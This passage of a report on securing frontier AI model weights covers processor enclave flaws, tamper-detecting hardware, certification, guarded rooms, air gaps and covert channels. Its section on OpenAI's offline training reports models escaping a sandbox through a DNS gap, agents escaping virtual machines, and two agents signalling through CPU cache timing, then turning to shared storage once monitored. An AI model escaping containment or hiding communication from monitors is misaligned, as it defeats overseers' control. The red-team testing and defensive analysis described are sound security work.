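The opposing view is that low-level code is secret, highly privileged, shared by every customer and slow or impossible to patch. The cases support most of this. One shared key exposed several generations of AMD processors, and secrecy prevented Schlüter and colleagues from examining Intel's. BreakFAST shows the danger of high privilege, because the security processor it misuses also sets the memory encryption keys. An attacker who can direct that processor's writes faces few remaining obstacles.

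Repairs are slow because they pass through several companies. AMD took 83 days to give its customers a fix for EntrySign, and Google published the flaw 48 days after that. Computer makers still had to build new motherboard firmware, and each owner had to install it. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) states that an operating system update cannot complete the repair. A server without the new motherboard firmware also cannot load microcode in the new format and has to stay on a version from October 2025, so it would not be able to load the August 2026 microcode for Skyfall from the operating system.

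The delays continue with newer flaws. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that AMD's first fixes for Mior and Skyfall were dated August 12, but the motherboard firmware was due to reach server makers only in November and December. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* (2026) dates some StackWarp fixes for embedded processors to October 2025 and others to February 2026. TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) describes a better example, in which AMD had fixes for two serious flaws in its TPM code, which stores keys and records how a machine started, about three months before the August report.

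So the word "impossible" applies mainly to the memory encryption. AMD has released or scheduled updates for nearly all the software-only attacks, and a developer that owns its servers can install them as soon as they are available. Hardware enforcement seems to leave fewer flaws and to require an attacker to have more access, but any flaw that remains lasts longer and affects more machines at once.

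This trade is worse for TEEs than for some other hardware. A TEE runs on the same chip as the intruder's software and shares caches, routes and settings with it. Skyfall, Mior and Fabricked each exploit something shared, and StackWarp depends on the host and the virtual machine sharing a processor core. A separate box that meters outgoing traffic shares none of these with the servers whose traffic it limits. It may still have flaws, but an intruder has far fewer ways to reach them.

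### Which attacks a locked room stops

Interposer attacks such as Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop cannot be used to read a server's memory if no attacker can physically touch the server. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the need for physical access rules out purely remote attackers. BadRAM is mostly ruled out too, but some memory modules leave their settings unlocked, and an intruder could change those settings through software. Modules with locked settings and AMD's start-up check protect against this.

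However, the protection has to cover the server's whole life. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that someone could plant an interposer during shipping, or a technician or contractor with rack access could install one. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection and tamper checks on delivered components. A developer who rents servers depends on the provider for these protections.

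A locked room also does not protect against keys stolen elsewhere. An attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key, and use it to pose as a protected machine when requesting the weight key from the developer's key broker. A broker that accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor would release the key. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights, which an intruder in the network may be able to copy. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only a list of specific processors known to be in secure places. This should be easy for a developer with its own data centre, because it knows which chips it installed. The list must be stored where an intruder cannot edit it.

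EntrySign, StackWarp, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Mior and Skyfall need no physical access to the server, and neither do attacks on flaws in management controllers. An intruder who has fully compromised the software already has the hypervisor and administrator rights, and may gain control of the start-up firmware through the management controller. Developers can put management controllers on a separate network that the servers cannot reach, and can require a check on start-up firmware that the host cannot switch off. Neither step would have stopped StackWarp or Skyfall, which need only control of the host. Developers depend on AMD's patches to stop those two attacks, or on a design that keeps the weight key out of the main processor.

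## Tests of hardware and buildings that reveal or react to tampering

A locked room protects a server's memory only if someone notices when attackers get in. Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone opened it, while tamper-responsive hardware reacts at once, usually by erasing keys. Tamper evidence is most useful before a machine holds any weights, because staff can inspect the machine on delivery and reject it if someone has opened it. Once it holds them, staff may not find a broken seal until after a thief has copied the weights.

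### Seals

A good seal is hard to open without damage and hard to copy. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, uses seals with random features that nobody can reproduce on purpose. Some have random scratches and blobs of solder, and others have randomly cut optical fibres. Inspectors record the pattern when they fit the seal, and a laboratory later checks for differences.

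Many ordinary seals do much worse. In the 1990s Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied 94 kinds of seal and found quick, cheap, low-tech ways to defeat all of them.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that attackers can probably defeat some older seals, but think they would struggle to do so undetected on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators. This is reasonable for their purpose of checking whether a developer is secretly breaking an agreement on how it uses its chips. It is much less reassuring about theft, because a thief may need to open only one machine.

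### Meshes and other sensors

A hardware security module (HSM) is a sealed device that stores keys and uses them on request. Its main barrier is usually a mesh of fine wires. Manufacturers print long, winding traces on a flexible sheet and wrap it around the circuit board, so anyone who drills through the sheet cuts a trace.

The simplest monitors measure the mesh's electrical resistance. A careful attacker can evade them by soldering a bridge across a small patch and cutting a hole inside it. Götte and Scheuermann calculate that bridging a 5-millimetre square of a 10-centimetre-square mesh changes the resistance by only 0.25%, which is easy to miss if the reading also drifts with temperature.

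A more sensitive method sends a sharp pulse into the mesh and times the echoes. Damage creates an extra echo, as Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) explains. Götte and Scheuermann (2025), in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, built such a monitor from parts costing less than €10. It detected every attack they tested, including advanced ones such as micro-soldering and contact with an oscilloscope probe. They chose the attacks themselves, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would detect an attacker who has practised on the same design.

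A switch or light sensor can detect someone lifting the lid, and temperature and voltage sensors can detect attempts to freeze the memory or disturb the processor. A 1988 patent proposed running a cable through a pipe of pressurised gas, so that cutting the pipe would lower the pressure.

All of these sensors need power, so the device needs a battery and has to treat a loss of power as an attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the device computes its key from measurements of its own enclosure. If someone cuts the enclosure, even with the power off, the measurements change and the device can no longer produce the right key. Petrie and Aarne warn that computing the key might take seconds, while active sensors can react in about a millisecond. A running machine would probably need both.

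### Why devices erase the key

A device can overwrite a 32-byte key almost instantly. Overwriting a two-terabyte model on a disk that writes 5 gigabytes a second would take nearly seven minutes, and an attacker could stop it by cutting the power. Designers therefore encrypt the stored data and erase only the key. However, a key kept in the same memory cells for years can leave a physical trace that may survive a simple overwrite.

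Erasing the key does not protect unencrypted weights already in an accelerator's memory. Ordinary memory loses its contents without power, but at very low temperatures the contents can last for seconds or even minutes. The accelerator would have to encrypt this memory with a key it can erase, or overwrite the memory before losing power. Overwriting could take well under a second because accelerator memory is fast, but the chip has to be working and under the defender's control.

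Petrie and Aarne also consider destroying the accelerator, for example by discharging capacitors through it or igniting a reactive material on its surface. This would stop someone from using the chip in breach of an agreement. A developer guarding weights only needs to erase the data, which is easier and, if the alarm is false, much cheaper.

### What a certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices that perform encryption and hold keys. NIST, the US standards agency, set it out in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). The standard has four levels, and the table shows the main physical requirements at the top two, based on the summary in AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024).

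| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Strong or hard, and resistant to probing through openings | The same |
| Where sensors must detect tampering | Removable covers and doors | The entire enclosure |
| Reaction | Immediate erasure of unprotected keys and other secrets | The same |
| Seals, if used | Individually numbered or identifiable | The same |
| Abnormal temperature and voltage | Built-in protection, or tests showing that the device stays secure | Built-in protection |
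| Faults that an attacker induces | No specific requirement | Protection required |

A Level 3 device does not have to detect someone drilling through a solid wall of its case. This matters for weights because, under the SL5 draft, encryptors on links between sites need only meet Level 3. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that is enough, or whether developers need the encryptors that the National Security Agency certifies for government use.

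Laboratories test products according to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24759, as modified by NIST. For each requirement, the standard specifies the evidence the manufacturer must supply and the tests the laboratory must carry out. A certificate records that a product met the requirements of its level, but it includes no estimate of how long the product would hold out against a particular attacker.

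IBM's 4770 is an HSM certified at Level 4, on a card that plugs into a server. According to its security policy (IBM, 2023), one circuit board holds the batteries, another does the computing, and a sensor reports to a tamper controller. The software has four layers: start-up code that is effectively impossible to modify, more start-up code that IBM can rewrite, a special-purpose version of Linux, and the program that handles requests. Even at Level 4, then, the trusted computing base includes a Linux kernel. The tested version was based on kernel 3.1, which first came out in 2011, though IBM may have added later security fixes.

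The 4770's certification covers only the firmware versions IBM lists. An operator who installs an urgent fix may have to run an uncertified version until a laboratory has tested it. IBM obtained the certification under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. Certificates under that standard became historical on September 21, 2026, according to Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. This affects buyers who need a current certificate but does not weaken the hardware.

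The certificate does not cover some attacks. Both IBM's policy for the 4770 and NIST's *Certificate #4079*, which covers the earlier 4769, mark "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. Under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, this category included attacks that work out keys from a device's timing or power use. FIPS 140-3 treats such attacks as a separate area.

For weights, a more serious gap is that the certificate doesn't cover who uses the module, and an intruder with valid credentials can use it without touching its case. Götte and Scheuermann also note that a memory error in an HSM's externally accessible software can reveal all its secrets. The best modules withstand every publicly known physical attack, so attackers are more likely to get in through the software.

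Manufacturers publish little about their tamper sensors, so the lack of a public break is limited evidence that a device is secure. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at the top level in 2025, and no one had publicly broken any of them. But they think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they say the cost of doing so per device is hard to estimate.

### Radio sensing and spinning meshes

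In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) placed two antennas inside a working rack server and measured how radio waves travelled through the case. Inserting a metal object changes how the waves travel. For ten days, a robot repeatedly lowered a 1-millimetre-thick needle into the server to a depth of 4 centimetres while the processor load varied.

The researchers set the threshold high enough to avoid any false alarms. A laboratory instrument then detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and a cheap radio chip detected it at 90 to 108. They had left out about 50 other positions that the needle could reach, mostly in parts of the case where the radio signal was weak. They had also drilled the holes beforehand, and a real attacker's drilling might be easier to detect.

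In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues tried a thinner needle at 250 positions in a desktop computer. They used a much narrower radio band, which makes detection harder but interferes less with other equipment. They also added a panel of 64 small reflectors that can change how the waves travel. The table shows how a single cooling fan affected the results.

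| Set-up | Readings with no needle that raised an alarm | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, reflectors tuned, same threshold | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, reflectors tuned, threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the reflectors removed most of the fan's effect. But these rates are per reading, so at 2.4%, a monitor that took one reading a second would raise about 86 false alarms an hour. The zeros are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers set each threshold at the largest disturbance they had measured without a needle, and a longer test could well produce a larger one.

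The 2022 design by Götte and Scheuermann makes a cheap, coarse mesh harder to attack by spinning it around a stationary computer at about 1,000 turns a minute. An attacker has to either stop the mesh, which its accelerometer should detect, or use a robot that spins with it. Ten centimetres from the axis, the acceleration is over 100 times that of gravity, far more than a person could tolerate. The acceleration from even severe earthquakes rarely exceeds a tenth of gravity, so they are unlikely to cause a false alarm.

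The main weakness is the axle, where the mesh moves slowly and the shaft passes through it. The evidence for the design's security is also mostly calculation. Götte and Scheuermann built a prototype and tested whether an accelerometer made for cars could detect braking of the mesh, which is only part of what an attacker would have to overcome.

### Cooling and repairing a sealed rack

An ordinary HSM is difficult to scale up because its mesh sits in a layer of epoxy that traps heat. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that only about 30 watts of heat could escape from a processor through a layer 5 millimetres thick and 5 centimetres square, compared with 600 watts under a normal cooler. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. The spinning mesh allows air cooling because it can have gaps and still pass over every part of the computer once per turn.

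For liquid cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest running the coolant pipes through the enclosure wall, perhaps with a protective layer that liquid can pass through. Alternatively, coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. For air cooling, they suggest metal-coated foam with no straight path through it, and a radio sensor to monitor the foam's shape. Power and network cables also have to cross the wall, and each opening is another place to attack.

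Petrie and Aarne think that enclosures around whole trays or racks would be quicker to develop than smaller ones, because they would not need to fit a particular accelerator so closely. But an attacker who opened one would reach many accelerators, and staff would have to open it more often for repairs.

Meta's published figures give a rough idea of how often accelerators fail. When the company trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, faulty accelerators interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days, and faults in their memory interrupted it another 72 times. This is about one fault per 4,000 accelerator-days. At that rate, a rack of 72 accelerators would have a fault about every eight weeks.

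A restart presumably fixes many of these faults. If one in five needs a technician, staff would open each rack about 1.3 times a year. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, they would open about five racks a day, not counting repairs to pumps, power supplies, switches and cables.

Spare accelerators would reduce the number of openings. If a rack kept eight of its 72 accelerators in reserve, the spares would last about six years if one fault in five was permanent, and just over one year if every fault was. This would leave 11% of the accelerators idle, but Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would typically tolerate a cost increase of only 1% to 2%, or 5% if regulations required it. They also expect spares to work better in racks like NVIDIA's NVL72, where central switches connect the accelerators, than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

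Sealing each accelerator board separately may be more practical, because staff could then replace a failed board without opening its enclosure. But each board would need its own sensors, a way to get heat out, and encrypted links to other boards.

If staff have to open an enclosure, an attacker can exploit the time while the sensors are off. Götte and Scheuermann suggest giving each module a secret identity that it erases if someone tampers with the module. The operator would give a technician a signed token to shut down one module during a fixed period, and would check that module's identity after the repair. The token doesn't prevent an authorised person from planting something, so independent witnesses could watch the technician.

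### False alarms and slow reactions

A large training run spreads over many racks, and losing one can stop the whole run until staff restart it from the last saved snapshot. With 1,000 racks, one false alarm per rack per year would stop the run nearly three times a day. Limiting stoppages to one a month would require each rack to average no more than one false alarm in 83 years. For a sensor that takes a reading every second, that is one false alarm in 2.6 billion readings. A ten-day experiment is far too short to demonstrate such a low rate.

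The monitor could wait for several bad readings, or for bad readings from two kinds of sensor, before it erased anything. Either rule would reduce false alarms but give an attacker more time. The second would also help an attacker who could disable one of the sensors.

It is probably better to make false alarms less disruptive. If a rack holds only temporary keys, the key broker can issue new ones after staff have inspected the rack. A false alarm then leads to an inspection and the loss of any work since the last snapshot, so operators can set the sensors to erase keys quickly. The broker's own keys are harder to replace. Operators of HSMs already handle this problem by keeping copies of their secrets in several modules at different sites, although each copy gives attackers another target.

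Attackers can also set off alarms deliberately. Staat and colleagues point out that jamming their radio would trigger the tamper response. They present this as a strength, because jamming doesn't help anyone steal the secrets, but an attacker could use it to shut down a data centre repeatedly.

The sensors also rely on code. A mesh monitor needs firmware to compare each reading with a stored reference, and a radio monitor needs more code to account for fans, temperature and changing loads. In the design by Staat and colleagues, the monitor signals a break-in to the main computer, which then deletes the data. An intruder with full control of that computer could ignore the signal. To protect weights, the sensor circuit should be able to erase the key without the main computer.

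After a repair, staff can record a new reference for radio monitoring, whereas they usually cannot reseal a mesh. But an intruder who can trigger a new recording through software could make the monitor accept a tampered machine as normal. Before recording, the monitor should therefore require something that the network cannot supply, such as a physical switch inside the enclosure or a signed token.

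### Guards, doors and control SR-9

The SL5 draft places all hardware on the protected network in "Red Zones". These follow some of the requirements in ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on rooms for their most sensitive information. Thiergart and colleagues would choose the requirements according to whether the developer is worried only about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage and theft of research.

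The draft requires walls, floor and ceiling to form a continuous barrier, including around pipes and air ducts, and to muffle conversations inside. It bans windows unless safety rules require them. Every entrance and exit needs a vestibule with interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person following the first. Intrusion sensors must cover the entry points, with motion detectors inside. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the zone, and they must escort outside technicians at all times. With several repairs a day, a large site would need many such staff.

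After an alarm, guards must arrive within 15 minutes if staff have locked sensitive material in approved containers, and within five minutes if it is in the open. Running accelerators presumably count as in the open, because nobody can lock them in a safe. But Schneier put the time for the TEE.fail memory attack at three minutes, so an attacker already at the right server could finish before the guards arrived. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1973 lecture in which Boak said that even the best safes withstand an expert for only several minutes. Protecting the key therefore requires a faster, automatic reaction, though guards can still limit a break-in.

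Control SR-9 of the draft, "Tamper Resistance and Detection", covers reactions to tampering. Thiergart and colleagues want protection wherever an accelerator holds readable data, including its computing cores and memory as well as its key storage. They also want chip makers to guard against tampering from design through manufacture, because a backdoor built into the chip could bypass every later protection. Under the draft, staff would inspect delivered components with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, and would repeat the inspections periodically.

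SR-9 leaves the choice of mechanism to each developer's risk assessment, and the response "may include" erasing data. It does not set a reaction time or an acceptable rate of false alarms, so a developer could claim to follow it with anything from a lid switch to a full mesh. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protection would take roughly four to eight years from the start of serious work to displace older chips in frontier development.

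The draft building standard has a similar weakness, because the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the site meets the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues say it is unresolved whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

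## The record of isolated networks, and what training needs from outside

Isolation removes the network connections that remote attackers would use, while guards and tamper sensors deal with attackers who come to the hardware. Developers use "isolated" to describe anything from a system behind a strict firewall to one with no network cable, and these arrangements protect weights to very different degrees.

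The mildest form of isolation cuts off live internet access but leaves the machines connected to other networks, with filters that block everything except approved traffic. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that OpenAI had made its internal systems refuse internet connections by default, which is only a software setting, and had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure.

A data diode enforces one-way transfer physically, by carrying light in only one direction, instead of relying on a setting. Most network software waits for the receiver to confirm that each piece of data has arrived, but no confirmation can come back across a diode. The sender has to transmit without it, usually adding extra data that lets the receiver repair errors. To protect weights, the diode should point inward, towards the network that holds them. An attacker can still send a malicious file through it, but gets no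 reply over that link and has to program every later step in advance. Power stations often point their diodes outward, so that engineers elsewhere can read the sensors but nobody can send commands back. That protects the station from sabotage, but the same arrangement would let a thief send weights out.

A full air gap has no network connection in either direction, so people carry all data in and out, usually on a disk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has proposed that AI systems should be able to operate offline, isolated from untrusted networks.

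### An air-gapped network with enclaves inside it

Thiergart and colleagues propose a design with two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, on which the developer builds, trains and uses its models. This network has no connection to any other, and no part of it serves the public. The inner one surrounds each weight enclave, which sits within a single facility on the network. An intruder who has taken over an enclave must get the weights past the enclave's cap on outgoing data and then across the network's air gap.

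The draft requires code in the enclaves to be tested and signed, and it bans interactive coding there. Rules are looser in the rest of the SL5 Network. Researchers can try out code that has not been through full human review, and models can write and run their own experiments in confined machines with few privileges. Less sensitive models can run there too. The strict rules therefore apply to a fairly small amount of software, and most research happens on machines without direct access to the protected weights.

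The outer network can cover several sites, including specially built offices in a city such as San Francisco that follow the same Red Zone rules as the data centres. This solves a problem Thiergart raised in the talk *Security*: engineers at leading developers do not want to move to data centres in the desert. But such a network is "air-gapped" only in a looser sense. The links between sites run outside the buildings, where an eavesdropper can reach the cables, so encryption has to protect the traffic, whereas a network in a single room is protected by having no cable to the outside. Every office also adds people, machines and disks to guard.

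If the developer also sells access to the model over the internet, it has to keep another copy of the weights on servers outside the air gap, and the SL5 Network does not protect that copy.

### How attackers crossed earlier air gaps

Stuxnet, which security researchers identified in 2010, is the most famous attack on an isolated network. It reached the computers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, probably through contractors and on USB drives. It exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not known about, then altered the speed of the plant's centrifuges until many of them broke. Its makers wanted to sabotage the plant, so they didn't need to get data out, and they had programmed it to work without further instructions. It would therefore also have worked across a data diode that let data in but not out.

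Two years earlier, a worm called agent.btz had spread through the US military's classified networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that it started when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. The worm could copy information onto other flash drives. It is not publicly known whether any secrets left that way.

*Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), by the security company ESET, surveys 17 sets of attack tools built for air-gapped networks over about 15 years. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap and attacked Windows computers. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows automatically running programs from a newly inserted drive.

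The attackers usually start by infecting an internet-connected computer. When someone plugs a USB drive into it, the malware copies itself to the drive. When someone unaware of the infection then uses the drive to move files to an isolated machine, the malware collects documents there and hides them on the drive. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the documents go to the attackers.

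ESET reported in 2024 that a spying group called GoldenJackal had targeted isolated machines at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and at a European government organisation between 2022 and 2024. Its tools also travelled on USB drives and could bring files back out.

These cases cannot give a failure rate, because they include only detected attacks and nobody knows how many air-gapped networks have never been breached. They do show that air gaps fail where staff carry data across them. The attackers used this existing route and did not need exotic physics.

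The danger to weights depends on how much the disks can hold. The tools in ESET's survey mostly collected documents, which fit easily on a cheap flash drive, while the example model takes up two terabytes. A solid-state drive that holds that much now fits in a pocket, so a developer with no outgoing cable but a relaxed policy on disks in effect has a very fast outgoing link that runs a few times a day.

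One physical remedy is to destroy every disk that enters, so that the disks carry data only inward, like a data diode. Another is to put results that have to leave on low-capacity media. Even a model compressed to half a terabyte would fill 20 write-once discs of 25 gigabytes each, and a guard can count discs without trusting any software.

### Radio, sound, heat and power

An intruder with full control of an isolated computer can also use it as a transmitter. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have demonstrated many ways to do this. The table gives the highest rates they reported for five methods and the time each would take at that rate.

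| Signal | Demonstration | Rate | Where the receiver has to be | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from the processor | BitWhisper (2015) | 8 bits an hour | Within 40 centimetres | 32 hours | 114 million years |
| Noise from the cooling fan | Fansmitter (2016) | 900 bits an hour | Within 8 metres | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
| Slow magnetic fields from the processor | ODINI (2018) | 40 bits a second | Within 1.5 metres | 6 seconds | 6,300 years |
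| Changes in power use | PowerHammer (2018) | 1,000 bits a second | On the computer's own power line | 0.26 seconds | 254 years |
| Radio waves from the memory | RAMBO (2024) | 1,000 bits a second | Within a few metres | 0.26 seconds | 254 years |

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so leaking one at 1,000 bits a second would take about 254 years. If the thief split the file among 10,000 servers, each leaking a different part at the full rate, the theft would take a little over nine days. Even so, stealing weights this way looks close to impossible, because the thief would have to receive 10,000 separate signals without mixing them up. For the power method, that would mean a probe on each of 10,000 cables.

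Either of the two fastest methods would leak a key before anyone could react. Keeping the key in hardware that the host cannot read prevents this, because the server's software cannot broadcast a key that never appears in its memory.

The demonstrations mostly used one or a few computers in a laboratory. A data centre has thousands of similar machines whose fans, power supplies and memory produce noise, which would make any single signal harder to pick out. But an intruder who controlled many of those machines could make them transmit the same short key in sync.

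Shielding makes stray signals harder to pick up. The draft standard calls for TEMPEST countermeasures, the US government's term for controlling such signals. These include metal shielding around the room, power supplies conditioned so that nobody can read the machines' activity from the power line, and a ban on wireless devices. The standard also bans cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment, which removes some of the most convenient receivers. Racks that process protected weights would also have shielded enclosures built to a National Security Agency specification, NSA 94-106.

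That specification requires about 100 decibels of reduction across most radio frequencies, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so this shortens the range about 100,000 times. A signal readable from seven metres away would in principle fade within a tenth of a millimetre. But real enclosures have doors, vents and cable openings, and each one can leak if a builder or technician makes a mistake.

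Shielding is much less effective against low-frequency magnetic fields, and the same specification requires only about 20 decibels of attenuation at one kilohertz. Guri's ODINI demonstration used such fields to send data out of a metal enclosure designed to block radio. Its range was at most 1.5 metres, so the attack fails if the developer can keep strangers and unapproved devices farther than that from the racks.

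### What a training run takes in and sends out

Training a leading model requires a great deal from outside, which makes an isolated network harder to defend. The table lists the main needs and a substitute for each. Several of the substitutes come from the draft standard. The delays in the last column are rough estimates, because the draft does not set any.

| Need | Isolated substitute | Likely delay |
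|---|---|---|
| Fresh training data | Disks or an inward diode into a staging area, then automatic screening and human review | About a day to copy; days or weeks to screen |
| Code changes, many times a day | Writing and trying out code on the wider isolated network; testing and signing before it enters an enclave | Minutes on the wider network; hours or days for an enclave |
| Software packages | An internal copy of public package collections, which staff refresh in screened batches | Days |
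| Live websites for AI agents | Saved pages and imitation sites | None during a run, but the content gets out of date |
| Logs and measurements | Screens inside the network | None for staff on site; staff elsewhere cannot see them |
| Crash dumps | Debugging inside, or repeating the crash with random weights | Hours or days |
| Vendors' engineers | Escorted visits instead of remote login | A day or more for each visit |
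| Links between training sites | Encrypted disks that couriers carry | About a day for each exchange |

Copying the training data in is quick. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 20 trillion tokens, or roughly 80 terabytes of text. At 10 gigabits a second, that text crosses an inward diode in 18 hours. Incoming data needs no speed cap, because nobody can steal weights by sending data in.

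Screening takes much longer. If an average document is five kilobytes, 80 terabytes is 16 billion documents. A program that flagged one in 10,000 would leave 1.6 million for people to read, which would take 13 people a year at one minute each. Thiergart and colleagues would let a developer review only a sample of the flagged documents if the sample is large enough to show that the screening works. They would also set stricter thresholds for riskier material, such as training data and code that runs the infrastructure.

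Crash dumps are the hardest outgoing data to handle. When a program fails, engineers often save everything that was in memory and send it to whoever wrote the software. A dump from an accelerator that is running a model can contain readable weights, and full dumps from five of AMD's MI455X accelerators could hold the entire two-terabyte model. The dump has to stay inside, so the vendor's engineer has to come in to examine it. Engineers can avoid the visit by reproducing the crash with random weights and sending out that dump, but only if the fault does not depend on the particular weights.

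Receiving software packages several days late delays security fixes, but this matters less on a network that outsiders cannot reach. The delay also gives the rest of the world time to discover tampering in a new version.

Waiting for code to be signed probably slows research the most. A researcher who makes ten small changes a day, each based on the result of the last, can make only one or two if every change needs half a day of checks. The draft's two-tier network limits this delay to work that involves protected weights, but that includes much of the work on the newest model.

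### OpenAI moves its training offline

OpenAI tested part of this in the autumn of 2026, though mainly to stop its own models from reaching the outside world. It had already tightened its research network over the summer, after test models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes, fewer shared services and tighter separation from the internet. The company wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, many research jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to the new environment.

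On September 20, one of the models got out anyway during a search exercise in training, when it was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. DNS is a common weak point because each lookup sends out a name, and that name can contain a message.

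The monitoring raised an alarm, but the training job ran for another two and a half hours after staff began investigating, according to 林 (2026) in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*. There is no suggestion that the model took any weights. Still, under the example cap of one terabyte a day, a thief could send out 104 gigabytes in that time, about a fifth of the compressed model. OpenAI says that, before resuming training, it improved its systems for monitoring and stopping jobs.

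OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools until October 1. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated October 23, describes how work restarted. Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, now uses an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages for all of OpenAI's leading models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI will keep this rule until better safeguards exist, and that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on October 9.

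*OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) explains why OpenAI kept web tasks in training, although dropping them would have been safer. Customers want models that can find information, operate websites and use software, and a model that never practised these things would not be trained for that work. Saved pages work well for practising reading and searching. They are probably worse for practising booking a flight or dealing with a site that has changed since yesterday, unless somebody builds an imitation that responds as the real site would.

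The result is still far from an air gap. OpenAI needs outside connections to run and monitor experiments, and APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) lists measurements, logs and sign-in among the reasons. In OpenAI's tests, agents used one of these connections to get out. They reached a supposedly blocked login function of the measurement service, then had the service fetch outside web addresses for them. In principle a developer could run all of these services inside the boundary, so the need for outside links seems to come from how the infrastructure developed rather than from training itself.

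OpenAI tested the research environment by having teams of its strongest models attack a separate copy of it. It gave them the source code, the settings and information about possible weaknesses. Constantin reports that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents combined several flaws to escape from their virtual machines, and OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel and several other open-source projects.

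Two agents also found a way to communicate between virtual machines on the same physical computer, even though the machines had no network connection or shared files the agents could write to. One agent pushed data out of the processor's cache, and the other measured how quickly it could read that data back, so that a slow read could mean 1 and a fast read 0. APPSO notes that most of these tests gave the agents a hint about the method or the encoding. After OpenAI began monitoring this channel, the agents turned to shared storage, according to 程. Machines that hold weights should therefore be physically separate from machines that run untrusted code, because software isolation within one computer leaves too much hardware shared.

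The tests most relevant to full software compromise assumed that an agent already controlled the host computer and checked whether the surrounding network still kept it in. 林 also describes these tests. OpenAI said that its agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. This is encouraging, but it does not rule out difficult ways out, and it depends on the monitors, which are software. OpenAI also expects future models to find flaws that the company does not yet know about.

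### Models on classified networks

Governments already run finished models on isolated networks. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies, after 18 months of work. The model could read files but did not learn from them. Anthropic announced in 2025 that US national security agencies were using its Claude Gov models in classified environments.

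These deployments are good evidence that isolated inference works as a service, but weaker evidence that it prevents theft, since the agencies would be unlikely to announce a breach. Their users are also a limited group of vetted people on the same closed network, so answers never have to reach the public internet.

A finished model needs little from outside the network. Staff carry it in once, and users inside then supply the prompts and read the answers. The software can stay the same for months, so checking new versions is a small share of the work. Training needs nearly everything in the table above, much of it every day. It also uses far more machines, which means more faults, engineer visits and debugging.

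Nevo therefore recommends that the US government start with small secure facilities that can run models but not do their main training. Full-scale facilities would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. The small ones could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it was dangerous enough to need protection. But by then the weights would have spent months on the ordinary training network, and moving them would not undo an earlier theft.

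In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. The March 2026 draft allows inference inside the enclaves for internal use, which fits the experience with classified networks better than a complete halt would.

### Can anyone screen the incoming data?

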